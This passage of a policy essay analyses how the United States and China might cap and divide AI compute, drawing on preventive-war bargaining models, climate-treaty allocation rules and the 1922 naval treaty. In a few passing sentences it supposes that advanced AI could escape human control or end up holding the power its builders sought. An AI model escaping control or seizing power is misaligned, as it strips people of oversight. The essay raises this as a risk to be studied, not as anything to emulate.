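where d is the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. With a fall of 0.5, as in the first row, it fights if that would destroy less than a third of the prize. With a fall of 0.1, as in the second row, it still fights if that would destroy less than about 9%. A long future therefore makes even a small decline worth resisting, provided that resistance is cheap.

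If fighting would destroy half the prize or more, no fall is large enough to satisfy the condition. A nuclear war between the United States and China would presumably destroy much more than half of the prize, so by this argument neither has much reason to start one deliberately. Refusing a cap and continuing to race would be far less destructive. The commitment problem is therefore a more plausible reason for the two countries to reject or abandon a cap than to go to war.

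### How both countries can expect to lose

In the model, a Chinese official who signed a cap would give up the chance to act before America's years of superior compute strengthened its demands on trade or Taiwan, and an American official would give up the best moment to pull ahead. Each can expect their own country to be the weaker one later.

The two sides cannot both be right about the same date, because one side's gain in relative power is the other's loss. They might disagree because each knows too little about its rival. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post that applies Fearon's argument to AI, points out that satellites can help estimate the size of a data center but reveal little about the algorithms running in it. This problem grows when developers keep their best models to themselves.

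The two officials could also agree on a forecast but worry about different parts of it. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the American advantage grows during the cap and disappears some years after it ends.

| Chance of winning a contest | Before the cap | Near the end of the cap | Some years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| China | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Near the end of the cap, the United States would get 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 from contesting and 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 from waiting. It would therefore rather break the cap and use its advantage before that advantage fades, for example by trying to build AI that improves itself before China can.

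China can anticipate this. If it signs, it expects a contest near the end of the cap, with a 0.1 chance of winning the two remaining prizes, worth 0.2 in expectation. If it contests at the start, it expects 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so it would need a concession worth at least 0.7 before the cap. If China could be sure that the United States would let the last period arrive, when China expects 0.6, a concession of 0.3 would be enough, even if the Americans took the whole prize in the middle period. American fear of later decline therefore makes the cap harder for China to accept now.

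This reasoning affects policy only if leaders believe that so much is at stake. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, treats it as an open question whether China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Such disempowerment would mean that the Communist Party lost power or that China stopped being a great power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction without concrete evidence of it. Their disbelief would make preventive war less likely, but it might also lead them to underestimate the danger of AI escaping human control.

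American officials seem to take the stakes more seriously, at least in public. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled away is close to the belief that makes a commitment problem severe. The remark may also be partly a bargaining position, since a government that seems very afraid of losing can ask for more.

### What could make a bargain hold

Slower change in the balance of power would help, because a rival could compensate the declining state for each step. Suppose there are three periods, each worth 1, and a state's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.6 immediately after the first. Contesting at the start is worth 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and waiting is worth at most 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2, so the state contests. If the same drop is spread over two periods, to 0.75 in the second and 0.6 in the third, waiting at the start is worth up to 1 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.5, so the state waits.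 In the second period, contesting is worth 1.5 and waiting up to 1.6, so it waits again.

Compute is a source of power, so if the United States let China have more chips in return for signing, China could use them to bargain harder later. Fearon describes the same problem with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to demand more. The two countries then fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

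Conceding territory is less of a problem when it can be divided into small enough pieces. Powell shows that if each concession changes the military balance only slightly, the states can keep adjusting the terms without fighting. A sudden jump in power can still lead to war, but it has to be fairly large. If fighting would destroy 10% of the value, it takes a jump of about 11 percentage points to ensure war. Negotiators could easily divide chips into small lots, but AI ability may not grow in small steps, because one more increase in compute or a better method could take a country past the point where AI largely builds its successors. Power could then shift suddenly even if chip stocks grew slowly.

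Side payments work best if they arrive before the balance shifts, because a promise to pay later has the same weakness as the original bargain. In classical European diplomacy, other powers expected a state that gained territory to let them make compensating gains, and sometimes it did. Fearon explains this as a way for the rising state to avoid a preventive attack. A modern payment might be medicines, money or access to AI services. These would strengthen the recipient less than chips would, but access to AI services is easier to withdraw, and Beijing knows that Washington could cut it off in a day.

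Monitoring can settle disagreements about what each side has. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published by AI Frontiers, proposes inspectors who would work inside laboratories and data centers, examine the hardware and question employees. But a government that learned its rival was further ahead than expected might be more inclined to act before it was too late.

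Inspections also do not bind the side that becomes stronger. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, notes that both states may want a guarantee against exploitation but know it will be worthless once one of them dominates. Monitoring helps mainly by giving warning. If inspectors noticed an unexplained order for chip-making equipment two years before the chips could be ready, the other government would have time to start building too. The warning would be much less useful if the forbidden step were a secret improvement in methods that took a few weeks to apply.

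Limits on latent capacity directly change p₂. In the first row of the table, the declining state contests because its chance later is only 0.3. If limits on its rival's chip factories and unused data centers raised that chance above 0.6, it would accept the bargain without having to trust its rival. A rising state might agree to such limits, as it might pay compensation, to remove the other side's reason to act first. The limits would still have to hold China back for long enough after the agreement ended. They would offer the United States little protection if China could finish a factory in six months.

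The declining state could also raise p₂ by keeping its own factories and power supply ready, but permanent readiness is expensive. Powell cites a letter President Dwight Eisenhower wrote in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower worried that paying indefinitely to stay ahead would drive the United States to war or to some kind of dictatorship, and he wondered whether the country might have a duty to start a war at the best moment. He did not start one, but a government that had to pay for years to keep empty data centers ready might likewise decide that abandoning the cap would be cheaper.

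Other researchers have looked for ways to restrain whoever gets the strongest AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests better lie detection, so that leaders could show they meant to keep a treaty, and AI systems that would refuse to help their own government disempower other countries. Foreigners would need to be able to check how such systems would behave and be sure that their owners could not retrain them afterwards. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might commit to restraint, finds this hard if adversaries are very confident that Washington will gain a decisive advantage and use it against them. If they are unsure, which the paper considers more realistic, restraint is more useful because it might reassure them enough to keep them from starting a preventive war.

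### Is there only one prize?

The two-period model treats AI as a prize that one country wins and the other loses. The case for this view rests on the possibility of a decisive advantage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a greater than 50% chance that a country which alone developed superintelligence would gain one. Once it had that advantage, no other country could punish it for breaking earlier promises. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, are less definite, offering a framework of factors that would make preventive attack more or less likely.

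Both countries can benefit from much of what AI produces, though, rather than competing for a single prize. A cancer drug discovered in Shanghai would also help patients in Ohio, and an American company can build its customer service on a Chinese open model. Suppose each country gains another 0.4 per period from such exchanges and loses those gains as soon as a contest begins. In the first row of the table, waiting would then be worth at least 1 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.7, compared with 1.6 for contesting, so the declining state would wait. Export controls and bans on each other's models reduce these shared gains, which weakens one of the reasons to keep a bargain.

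Winning the race could also be a disaster for the winner. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing to superintelligence makes strategic sense only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and governments know this. But the risks of war, losing control of the AI and undermining liberal democracy are also highest under those conditions. If those risks are large enough, both governments would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and each would race only because it expected the other to. This is called a trust dilemma.

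A trust dilemma is easier to escape than a contest for a decisive advantage. In a trust dilemma, both countries prefer mutual restraint, so each needs only enough evidence that the other is holding back, which inspectors could provide. In a contest, that evidence makes racing more attractive. Which situation the two governments are in depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Huawei's Eric Xu said that Chinese developers cannot yet see the risks Americans describe. If the Chinese government agreed, it would have little reason to think it was in a trust dilemma.

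Goldstein and Salib argue in Lawfare that the race is misguided, because the country that comes second could be annihilated in a war against an opponent with unassailable military dominance. They want the two countries to support a joint laboratory, a more ambitious way to share gains than a cap with side payments. The laboratory would create a new commitment problem if either government could take its work and continue alone.

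Another approach tries to make losing less dangerous. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead, and rejects threats of preventive attack. RAND's related strategy, AGI Rideout, aims to avoid disaster without relying on winning the race or slowing it. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons.

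Resilience raises p₂ without requiring the other government to promise anything, so it could make a cap easier to sign. But some defenses would alarm the other side. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes the worry that AI might enable a leak-proof missile defense and so neutralize an adversary's nuclear deterrent. Americans might want such a defense in case China pulled ahead, but Beijing would probably see it as preparation for an attack. Repairing vulnerable software and keeping spare parts for the power grid would be much less threatening.

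## Dividing a capped total: current shares, equal shares or population

Even if Washington and Beijing trusted each other to keep a cap, they would still have to decide how much of the permitted compute each could have. Diplomats have argued over a similar question since the early 1990s, when governments began negotiating limits on greenhouse gases. The published work on that question is about emissions. The applications to AI chips below are illustrations with rounded or invented numbers, and the authors named did not propose them.

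### Six principles from climate negotiations

| Principle | Rule for emissions | What it might mean for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | Future rights are in proportion to past emissions | The United States keeps about seven times as much as China |
| Equal shares per person | Rights are in proportion to population | China gets about four times as much as the United States |
| Historical responsibility | Countries that emitted more in the past get less, or pay more | The United States gives up the most |
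| Ability to pay | Richer countries bear more of the cost | The United States pays more of the cost of inspections and compensation |
| Contraction and convergence | The total shrinks while shares move toward equality per person by an agreed date | The United States starts far ahead, and China overtakes it before the end |
| Common but differentiated responsibilities | Every country has duties, but richer ones have heavier or earlier ones | Both countries accept limits, on different terms |

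Nearly every government has accepted the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities in the UN's 1992 climate convention, partly because it contains no numbers. The other principles are more definite and harder to agree on. *Sharing the emission budget* traces equal shares per person to egalitarian theories of justice. It traces historical responsibility and ability to pay to theories that give priority to the worst off, and grandfathering to neither. No single principle seems to be enough. Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, finds it appealing that those who caused the problem should solve it, but argues that this cannot fully settle who should bear the burden.

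### How Kyoto and Montreal turned principles into numbers

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted by the United Nations (1997), limited the emissions of industrialized countries from 2008 to 2012. Each had a percentage written into the treaty, and its limit for the whole period was

permitted emissions = percentage × emissions in 1990 × 5 years

A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 92% could emit 460 million tonnes over the five years. The targets were 92% for the European Community, 93% for the United States, 94% for Japan, 100% for Russia, 108% for Australia and 110% for Iceland. China and other developing countries had no numerical limit.

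The Kyoto Protocol based rich countries' limits mostly on their past emissions, with adjustments that each government bargained for, and set no binding limits for poor countries. A compute treaty on the same pattern might allow the United States 100% of its baseline and China 300%. With stocks of 7 and 1, their ceilings would be 7 and 3.

Kyoto also shows how an allocation can go wrong. Russia's economy had shrunk drastically since 1990, so a target of 100% of its 1990 emissions gave it far more rights than it needed, and the treaty let countries sell unused rights or save them for later. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Before the conference, the Senate had voted 95–0 against any agreement that bound America without setting limits for developing countries. Senators would probably object even more strongly to a compute cap that restricted American companies while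 China was free to grow.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave poorer countries more time instead of a permanent exemption. Under the original rules, published in the UN environment agency's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year could delay its cuts by ten years, as long as it did not exceed 0.3 kilograms in the meantime. With about 1.1 billion people, China could have used up to 330,000 tonnes a year.

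Governments later added more chemicals and more detailed timetables. In the current version, according to UNEP, most developing countries must freeze their use of HFCs, a group of refrigerants, from 2024, then cut it to 90% of the baseline in 2029, 70% in 2035, 50% in 2040 and 20% in 2045. The text also says that their ability to comply will depend on money and technology from richer countries. If a country reports that it cannot comply because this help has not arrived, the other parties suspend the penalty procedure while they consider the case. A Chinese negotiator might want a similar clause suspending China's duties if Washington failed to relax its chip controls as promised.

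A compute version of the ozone rule might freeze the American stock and let China's grow to a per-person ceiling. At one H100-equivalent for every 100 people, China could hold about 14 million, close to the 16 million that the big American cloud companies owned at the end of 2025. The ceiling would limit China only if it could make or buy that many.

*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* also let some countries add the output of unfinished factories to their 1986 baseline, as long as the factories were completed by the end of 1990 and the addition did not raise the country's use above 0.5 kilograms per person. Companies with half-built data centers would surely ask for the same treatment. Because American companies are building more of them, such a rule would probably raise the American ceiling more than the Chinese one, adding to the other disputes over baselines.

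The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. The delay created no lasting lead, because the ozone-depleting chemicals had substitutes and every country was supposed to stop using most of them eventually. Under a compute cap, both countries would keep using chips indefinitely, so ten extra years of growth for one could change which of them was stronger.

### Does past use create a right?

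In 2009 the political philosopher Simon Caney wrote that he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended grandfathering. Bovens (2011) defended it in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, starting from John Locke's account of how people come to own land. On this account, people may fence off unowned land if they leave enough equally good land for others and take no more than they can use. When good land runs short, nobody may fence off more, but existing farmers keep their farms, even if some are larger than others.

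Bovens applies this to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. Early factory owners used some of that capacity when there was plenty for everyone, and invested accordingly, so their investments still deserved some respect when it became scarce. Bovens points out that people accept this reasoning elsewhere. When fish stocks fell, the European Union set national quotas partly by how much each economy depended on fishing, rather than giving every citizen an equal catch.

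Bovens illustrates the argument's limits with an example about boats. If a lake becomes crowded, it seems fair to let existing owners keep their boats and make newcomers wait for a license, because the newcomers can find another lake or hobby. A poor country without emission rights has no such alternative and may remain poor. Bovens therefore thinks that the requirement to leave enough for others still applies, in a looser form, after people acquire a right, and that a serious violation can cancel the right. Under the resulting system, shares begin "unashamedly unequal" but steadily converge, while rich countries help poor ones pay for the change.

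Knight (*What is grandfathering?*, 2012) replies that people born after all the land is taken never had the chance to claim any, and that those who inherit land did nothing to earn it. Schuessler (*A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, 2017) also rejects the argument from Locke but defends grandfathering on other grounds.

Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, defends a moderate version in which past emissions are one reason among several for a larger share. They count because adjusting to a large cut is hard, not because past emitters own their share. In one example, two equally rich parties emit 10 and 5 tonnes and must together come down to 10. An equal split would take 5 tonnes from the high emitter and nothing from the other. Knight would allow them 6 and 4, because the high emitter has built a way of life around its emissions and would suffer more from a sudden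 halving. A third, poorer party might deserve more than either. Caney's main objection is that grandfathering would deny poor countries the energy to meet basic needs. That objection applies to a version based only on past emissions, which Knight also rejects.

American companies could use both arguments. They bought most of their chips legally, before any limit existed, and have invested hundreds of billions of dollars. But Locke's condition requires leaving enough, and as good, for others, and Washington has kept the best chips from Chinese buyers since 2022. His argument therefore gives little support to the part of the American lead that resulted from those restrictions. An American could answer that nobody has a duty to sell chips to a military rival, but that security argument only gives the United States a reason to want a larger share, not China a reason to think it fair.

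Knight's argument avoids this difficulty because it is about how much people rely on something, not how they got it. It supports letting Americans keep the chips that their companies and hospitals already depend on. It gives much less support to letting the American stock grow in proportion to its present size, because nobody relies on the additional chips yet.

### Blending current shares with population

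Raupach, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, combine grandfathering and equal shares per person in one formula:

share = (1 − w) × current share + w × population share

At w = 0 every country keeps its current share, and at w = 1 population alone determines the shares. Raupach and colleagues describe the formula as a simplified form of contraction and convergence. They applied it to the carbon dioxide the world could still emit with an even chance of limiting warming to 2°C. With w = 1, North America would have to cut its emissions by more than 15% a year and Africa by 1.4%. With w = 0.5, the required annual cut would be about 30% higher for North America than with w = 0, and about 70% lower for Africa. They concluded that a blend was the most viable option because either extreme would place impossible demands on some countries.

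The table applies the formula to AI compute. It assumes that the United States has 70% of the world's compute and 4% of its people, and that China has 10% of the compute and 17% of the people.

| w | United States | China | Everyone else | US–China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 10% | 20% | 7.0 |
| 0.25 | 53.5% | 11.75% | 34.75% | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 13.5% | 49.5% | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | 20.5% | 15.25% | 64.25% | 1.3 |
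| 0.82 | 16% | 16% | 68% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4% | 17% | 79% | 0.24 |

Most of the share the United States loses goes to countries other than China. As w rises from 0 to 0.5, the US share falls by 33 percentage points, while China's rises by 3.5. A government that wanted to stop China from catching up could accept a fairly high w, as long as India and Brazil received the difference.

China would have more to gain from population shares for chips than for carbon. A country gains from a higher w only if its share of the world's people exceeds its current share of whatever the treaty divides. China's compute per person is well below the world average, so it would gain. Its emissions per person are above the world average, so it does not benefit from equal carbon rights per person as India and Brazil do, according to Carbon Brief's *how to divide up carbon budgets fairly*. Raupach and colleagues found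 that the choice of w made little difference to the emissions cuts China would need.

The results also depend on which countries the formula covers, so agreeing on w would not by itself settle the split. Suppose a treaty divides only the combined compute of the United States and China. The United States starts with 87.5% of that total and China with 12.5%, while they have 19% and 81% of the combined population. At w = 0.5, the United States then gets 53% and China 47%, whereas the worldwide formula with the same w gives the United States 2.7 times China's share. The two countries' shares become equal at w = 0.55 instead of 0.82.

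The total could also be allocated by national income. Raupach and colleagues tried replacing current emissions with each country's share of world income and found only a moderate effect, because rich countries also tend to emit more. Allocating compute by income would have a much larger effect. The United States has roughly 26% of world income and China 17%, so the ratio of US to Chinese compute would fall from seven to about 1.5.

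Whether anyone would have to switch off chips depends on the size of the capped total. If the total were fixed at today's stock and w = 0.5, the United States would have to give up almost half of its chips. If the cap let the world's stock grow 1.9-fold, the United States could keep all its chips, and other countries would reach their shares by adding new ones. At the latest growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the stock would grow that much in about eight months. With equal American and Chinese shares (w = 0.82), the total would have to grow 4.4-fold for the United States to keep all its chips, which would take about 19 months. A somewhat higher cap would make redistribution much less painful for Americans, but it would also permit more powerful AI.

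### Equal states or equal people?

Under an equal ceiling, the United States and China would each have 40% of the world's compute if other countries kept their 20%. China's share would quadruple, but there would still be about four times as much compute per American as per Chinese person. Climate philosophers disagree over whether the basic right to emit belongs to states or individuals. If every state had an equal right to chips, Iceland would be entitled to as many as China, which nobody proposes. Parity between the two leading powers therefore has to be justified by their rivalry or their standing, not by a general principle of equal shares.

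Caney (2012), in *Just Emissions*, doubts that equality should apply to emissions in isolation. In Caney's view, people should have a fair share of everything they need, so someone with fewer emission rights can have more of something else. People also differ in their needs, and they want energy rather than emissions. If a government improves one person's energy efficiency so that 0.75 tonnes of emissions provides as much energy as 1 tonne does for a neighbor, Caney thinks it would be odd to call their unequal rights unfair.

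For compute, this suggests that side payments could fairly compensate a country for a lower chip ceiling. Caney notes that linking issues in this way helped in the ozone negotiations. He cites the diplomat Richard Benedick, who says governments reached agreement only because they combined limits on ozone-depleting chemicals with new technology, financial aid and the threat of trade restrictions. China joined in 1991, after richer countries agreed to set up a fund.

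But Caney also considers goods that people will not trade in this way. Citizens would not accept fewer votes in return for more money, because an equal vote expresses equal status. He sees no such symbolic value in emission rights, but chip ceilings might have some. If Beijing saw a lower ceiling as a public declaration of inferior status, payments might not make it acceptable.

### Where chips differ from carbon

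The climate principles were not designed to deal with a government's fear of a rival's gains. Emissions are a harmful by-product that countries would happily do without if they could keep the energy, and the United States loses no security if China replaces coal with solar power. AI chips, by contrast, are a productive asset, and part of their value to a government comes from having more than its rivals. If China learns to run twice as many AI agents on each chip, it can get by with fewer chips, but American generals may feel less safe. A division that leaves both populations better off could therefore still be unacceptable to one of the governments.

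The argument from historical responsibility is also weaker for compute than for carbon emissions. Much of the carbon dioxide that factories released in 1950 is still warming the planet, but a chip that ran in 2022 left nothing comparable behind. The chip may have trained a model that brought dangerous AI closer, or it may have done something harmless, such as recommending films. American companies have probably done more than Chinese ones to advance the most capable systems, so Beijing could reasonably ask them to pay more for safety research and inspections. But a charge based on all past compute would fall on harmless uses too. Chinese developers have also benefited from methods that American companies published.

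Climate scientists can also estimate the total to be divided, because warming rises roughly in line with cumulative emissions, but nobody knows how much compute the world could safely use. So each government could defend a total on safety grounds when it really wanted the division that went with it. Washington might prefer a total close to today's stock, because it could then argue strongly that switching chips off would be costly, while Beijing might prefer a higher one that left it room to grow.

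Kyoto limited emissions over five years, so a country could emit more in one year if it emitted less in another. A five-year allowance of AI operations would be riskier, because a country could use most of it in the first year to race to build much more capable AI. A limit that applied at every moment would prevent this, but would give countries less flexibility in an emergency, such as an epidemic.

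### What other countries could claim

India has slightly more people than China, so it would have the largest claim under equal shares per person. Indian diplomats could support China's argument about the right to development and then ask why China should hold several times as much compute as India. A possible answer, modeled on the ozone rules, is to exempt countries until they reach a set amount of compute per person.

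Many of these countries could not afford enough chips to fill their quotas, but trading would let them sell the unused rights. Raupach and colleagues think that trading carbon quotas could make very steep national cuts achievable. Trading compute quotas could also restore the American lead. If w is 0.5 and American companies buy half of third countries' rights, the American share would rise from 37% to about 62%, while China's would stay at 13.5%. If Chinese companies bought those rights instead, China's share would rise to about 38%, level with the United States. Both governments would want to restrict whom third countries could sell to, which would make the rights worth less to the sellers.

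Poorer countries might do better to ask for guaranteed access to AI services. By Caney's reasoning, a clinic in Kenya needs reliable diagnoses rather than chips, much as a household needs energy rather than emissions. But Kenya, like China, would have to worry about a foreign supplier cutting off the service.

Some countries have leverage that does not depend on any principle of fairness. Taiwan makes and packages most advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the memory, and the Netherlands makes machines that every leading-edge chip factory needs, so a cap on production would need their help. Malaysia and the Gulf states could offer sites to companies that had reached their limits at home, much as factories could escape Kyoto's limits by moving to countries without targets. The United States and China could agree on a ratio without asking anyone else. But to make it hold, they would have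 to count chips abroad or persuade the host countries to accept limits too, and those governments would expect something in return.

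## Proposals for equal and unequal ceilings

The best-known drafts of an AI treaty limit training runs but do not divide up the world's compute. Other writers want a bargain over trade, a fixed American advantage or a much narrower agreement. Nobody appears to have published a detailed timetable for closing the compute gap between the United States and China. The Center for American Progress offered a possible reason in September, when it warned that key groups may not engage with pacing AI until one of the two governments treats it as a priority, or at least a possibility.

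### Three proposals with one limit for everyone

| Proposal | Equal for both countries | Still unequal | Answer to worries about a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training limits, inspections, seats on the governing council | Chips, existing models | Losing the American lead is a cost worth paying |
| *A Narrow Path* | Training limits, licensing, inspections | Chips | A joint international laboratory |
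| *Keep the Future Human* | Training limits, licensing, chip tracking | Chips | Nobody can win a race to superintelligence |

The draft by Scher and colleagues treats the two countries most equally. Both would obey the same training limits, move any group of more than 16 H100s into monitored facilities and, at least at first, give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. They would also be the first two members of the agreement's governing council, which could later admit other powerful countries. Equal membership might matter to Beijing, since Chinese state media has demanded rules that bind both sides equally.

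Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, the two countries' chip stocks would stay unequal. They consider the objection that leaving the chips in place is too risky, because a country that broke the agreement could quickly start a forbidden training run. If governments scrapped the chips and the supply chain behind them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips anyway, so that people can go on using today's AI, and rely on monitoring. Scrapping the chips would leave both countries with none, but the one that could rebuild faster would then win if the agreement broke down.

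They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement would give up that lead, which they accept because superintelligence built by anyone would threaten everyone. They write that the agreement has to accommodate both countries' strategic interests, but in their main argument they don't propose a ratio of chips or answer a Chinese official who objects to a permanently smaller stock. The one thing China would get in return for joining is access to AI chips, since only members could own them in large numbers and members would direct their export controls at countries that stayed out. This would remove a Chinese grievance if Washington also dropped its present controls.

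*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, also leave chip stocks alone. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's survey, Miotti and colleagues want on-site inspectors, a registry of chip locations, satellite and aerial surveillance, and monitoring of power use. Aguirre wants to track chips from the factory and have developers prove cryptographically what they trained, but the survey lists no method in his proposal for finding hidden facilities.

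Because of that omission, the same rule would leave American officials with more doubts than Chinese officials if inspectors checked only what governments declared. American companies and local permits reveal a lot about data centers in the United States, while China publishes little. Koopmanschap and Barten also note that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips worldwide have no known owner.

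Miotti and colleagues propose an international laboratory for advanced research, so that a country giving up its lead would keep a share in the work. Aguirre argues that a race to superintelligence has no winner, because the AI would end up with the power its builders had hoped to gain. Neither answer would address the concerns of a Chinese official worried about ordinary uses of AI, for which the United States would still have seven times as many chips.

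### The threat of throttling

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published in Lawfare in October, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to pace AI if the deal puts it permanently in second place. They say Washington should therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests that Washington would hold back restrictions in exchange for China joining the slowdown. Goldstein and Salib (2025) had earlier taken a milder position in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, arguing that international collaboration was the rational American response to DeepSeek's success.

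The premise rules out a permanent freeze at 7:1 but allows an equal ceiling, a temporary ratio or a Chinese ceiling that rises over time. The pseudonymous alesziegler, in *alesziegler's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, also thinks neither country is likely to accept a subordinate position. alesziegler therefore expects either a continuing race or an equal ceiling on capabilities.

The threat of strict American enforcement works by making it worse for China to go without a deal. Rhodium Group projects that such enforcement would widen the 2030 compute gap far more if Chinese chip production grew slowly than if it grew fast. The more confident the Chinese government was in its own factories, the less reason it would have to bargain rather than wait out the threat.

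Washington would also have to promise to ease its restrictions, because Beijing gains nothing by signing if they continue anyway. Since the article appeared, the Commerce Department has restricted rented chips, which Washington might otherwise have used as a threat, but it could still offer to lift the rule. Renting chips to China would suit the United States better than selling them, because it could cut off access if China broke the deal. Chinese negotiators would prefer to own the chips for the same reason.

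Some American writers want to keep AI safety and trade apart. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that talks must be kept separate from the economic contest and that existential risks must not become bargaining chips. A social media account affiliated with Chinese state television had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China, and a threat of throttling would seem to confirm that warning. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would exclude export controls from the discussions and have the two sides exchange technical practices without negotiating. China Focus' prize essay *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) argues that cooperation on AI can succeed where trade could not.

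The two governments already discuss AI and trade together. Alongside the AI channel, the September summit produced a promise to keep working on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods. Fortune reported that, according to the White House, China also agreed to buy at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. But offering trade in the same package as an AI agreement is easier than threatening to withhold trade, because a government can accept an offer without appearing to give in.

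Congress tried a trade threat against the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The Jackson–Vanik amendment denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. In January 1975 Moscow rejected the condition and abandoned its trade agreement with Washington. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union fell from almost 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. Other disputes contributed, but the public demand clearly made it harder for Soviet leaders to comply. A private threat, or one tied to limits that also bound the United States, might have a better chance.

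### Fixed ratios and narrower deals

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a US–China compute ratio that would not require Beijing's agreement. The Biden administration tried to make the American compute advantage as large as possible. Under the proposal, the United States would instead maintain a "fixed, favorable" advantage and peg the quality of the chips it exports to the performance of China's own chips.

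Quality alone would not fix the ratio, because China could buy more chips. Washington would also have to set the quantity, roughly as

permitted exports = American additions ÷ desired ratio − China's other additions

where China's other additions are the chips it makes, smuggles or rents. If the United States adds 20 million H100-equivalents in a year and wants to add ten times as much as China, China may gain 2 million. If it gets 0.9 million from other sources, Washington can sell it 1.1 million. But if China gets 2.5 million by itself, the ratio falls to eight even if Washington sells nothing. Export policy can therefore raise China toward a ratio but cannot hold it there once Chinese factories are good enough. Only a treaty could do that.

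A treaty could also trade American chips for limits in small steps. Suppose the American ceiling stays at 16 million H100-equivalents while China's starts at 2 million and rises by 1 million each year that inspectors find no violations. After six years without violations, China's ceiling would reach 8 million, and the ratio would have fallen from 8:1 to 2:1. One million H200s, which the current American licensing rule could permit, would fill a year's allowance. Huawei's 2026 output of 880,000 H100-equivalents would nearly fill it by itself, so American chips would be a weak reward unless Chinese production faltered or the yearly steps were larger.

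Others would avoid a general cap. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall calls for a "competition floor." The two governments would coordinate only on weaponization and runaway AI, and the United States would otherwise compete without restraint and tighten export controls. Beall had just met Chinese advisers and AI laboratory directors, who complained first about export controls, then about limits on remote access and the blacklisting of companies. They then asked to shift the conversation from competition to managing risk. Their complaints suggest that relief from the controls would be valuable in a bargain, although Beall wants to offer none.

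In RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, also separates two kinds of competition. He recommends vigorous competition in ordinary AI and a deal that nobody build superintelligence. The ban would apply equally to both countries but might be enforced unequally. Hausenloy suggests that Trump could threaten cyberattacks on any data center that violated the deal, and says the United States could, if necessary, act alone to prevent China from building superintelligence. Beijing would probably want the right to make the same threat against American data centers.

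### Battleships at five, five and three

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 set unequal ceilings for great powers. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got less. The treaty also limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons. An AI treaty might similarly limit both a country's total chips and the size of each training run.

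The negotiators based the ratio on existing fleets and immediately argued about unfinished ships. The Americans wanted to scrap the *Mutsu*, a Japanese battleship they considered incomplete, but the Japanese insisted it was in service. Japan kept it, and in return the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. Disputes over half-built data centers might end in similar trades.

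Japan's navy had wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest permitted size. To Japanese planners, this small difference seemed to decide whether Japan could defend itself, because they believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be about 50% stronger than the defender. The American fleet would be 43% stronger than Japan's at the 70% ratio and 67% stronger at 60%.

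Tokyo accepted 60% partly because the treaty also stopped the United States from further fortifying Guam and the Philippines, which made an attack on Japan harder. American codebreakers had also read Japanese telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60%. Navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, thought that Japan could not afford an arms race against a much richer country and that the limit held back the United States more than Japan. Other officers, including his own naval adviser Katō Kanji, saw the limit as humiliating and dangerous.

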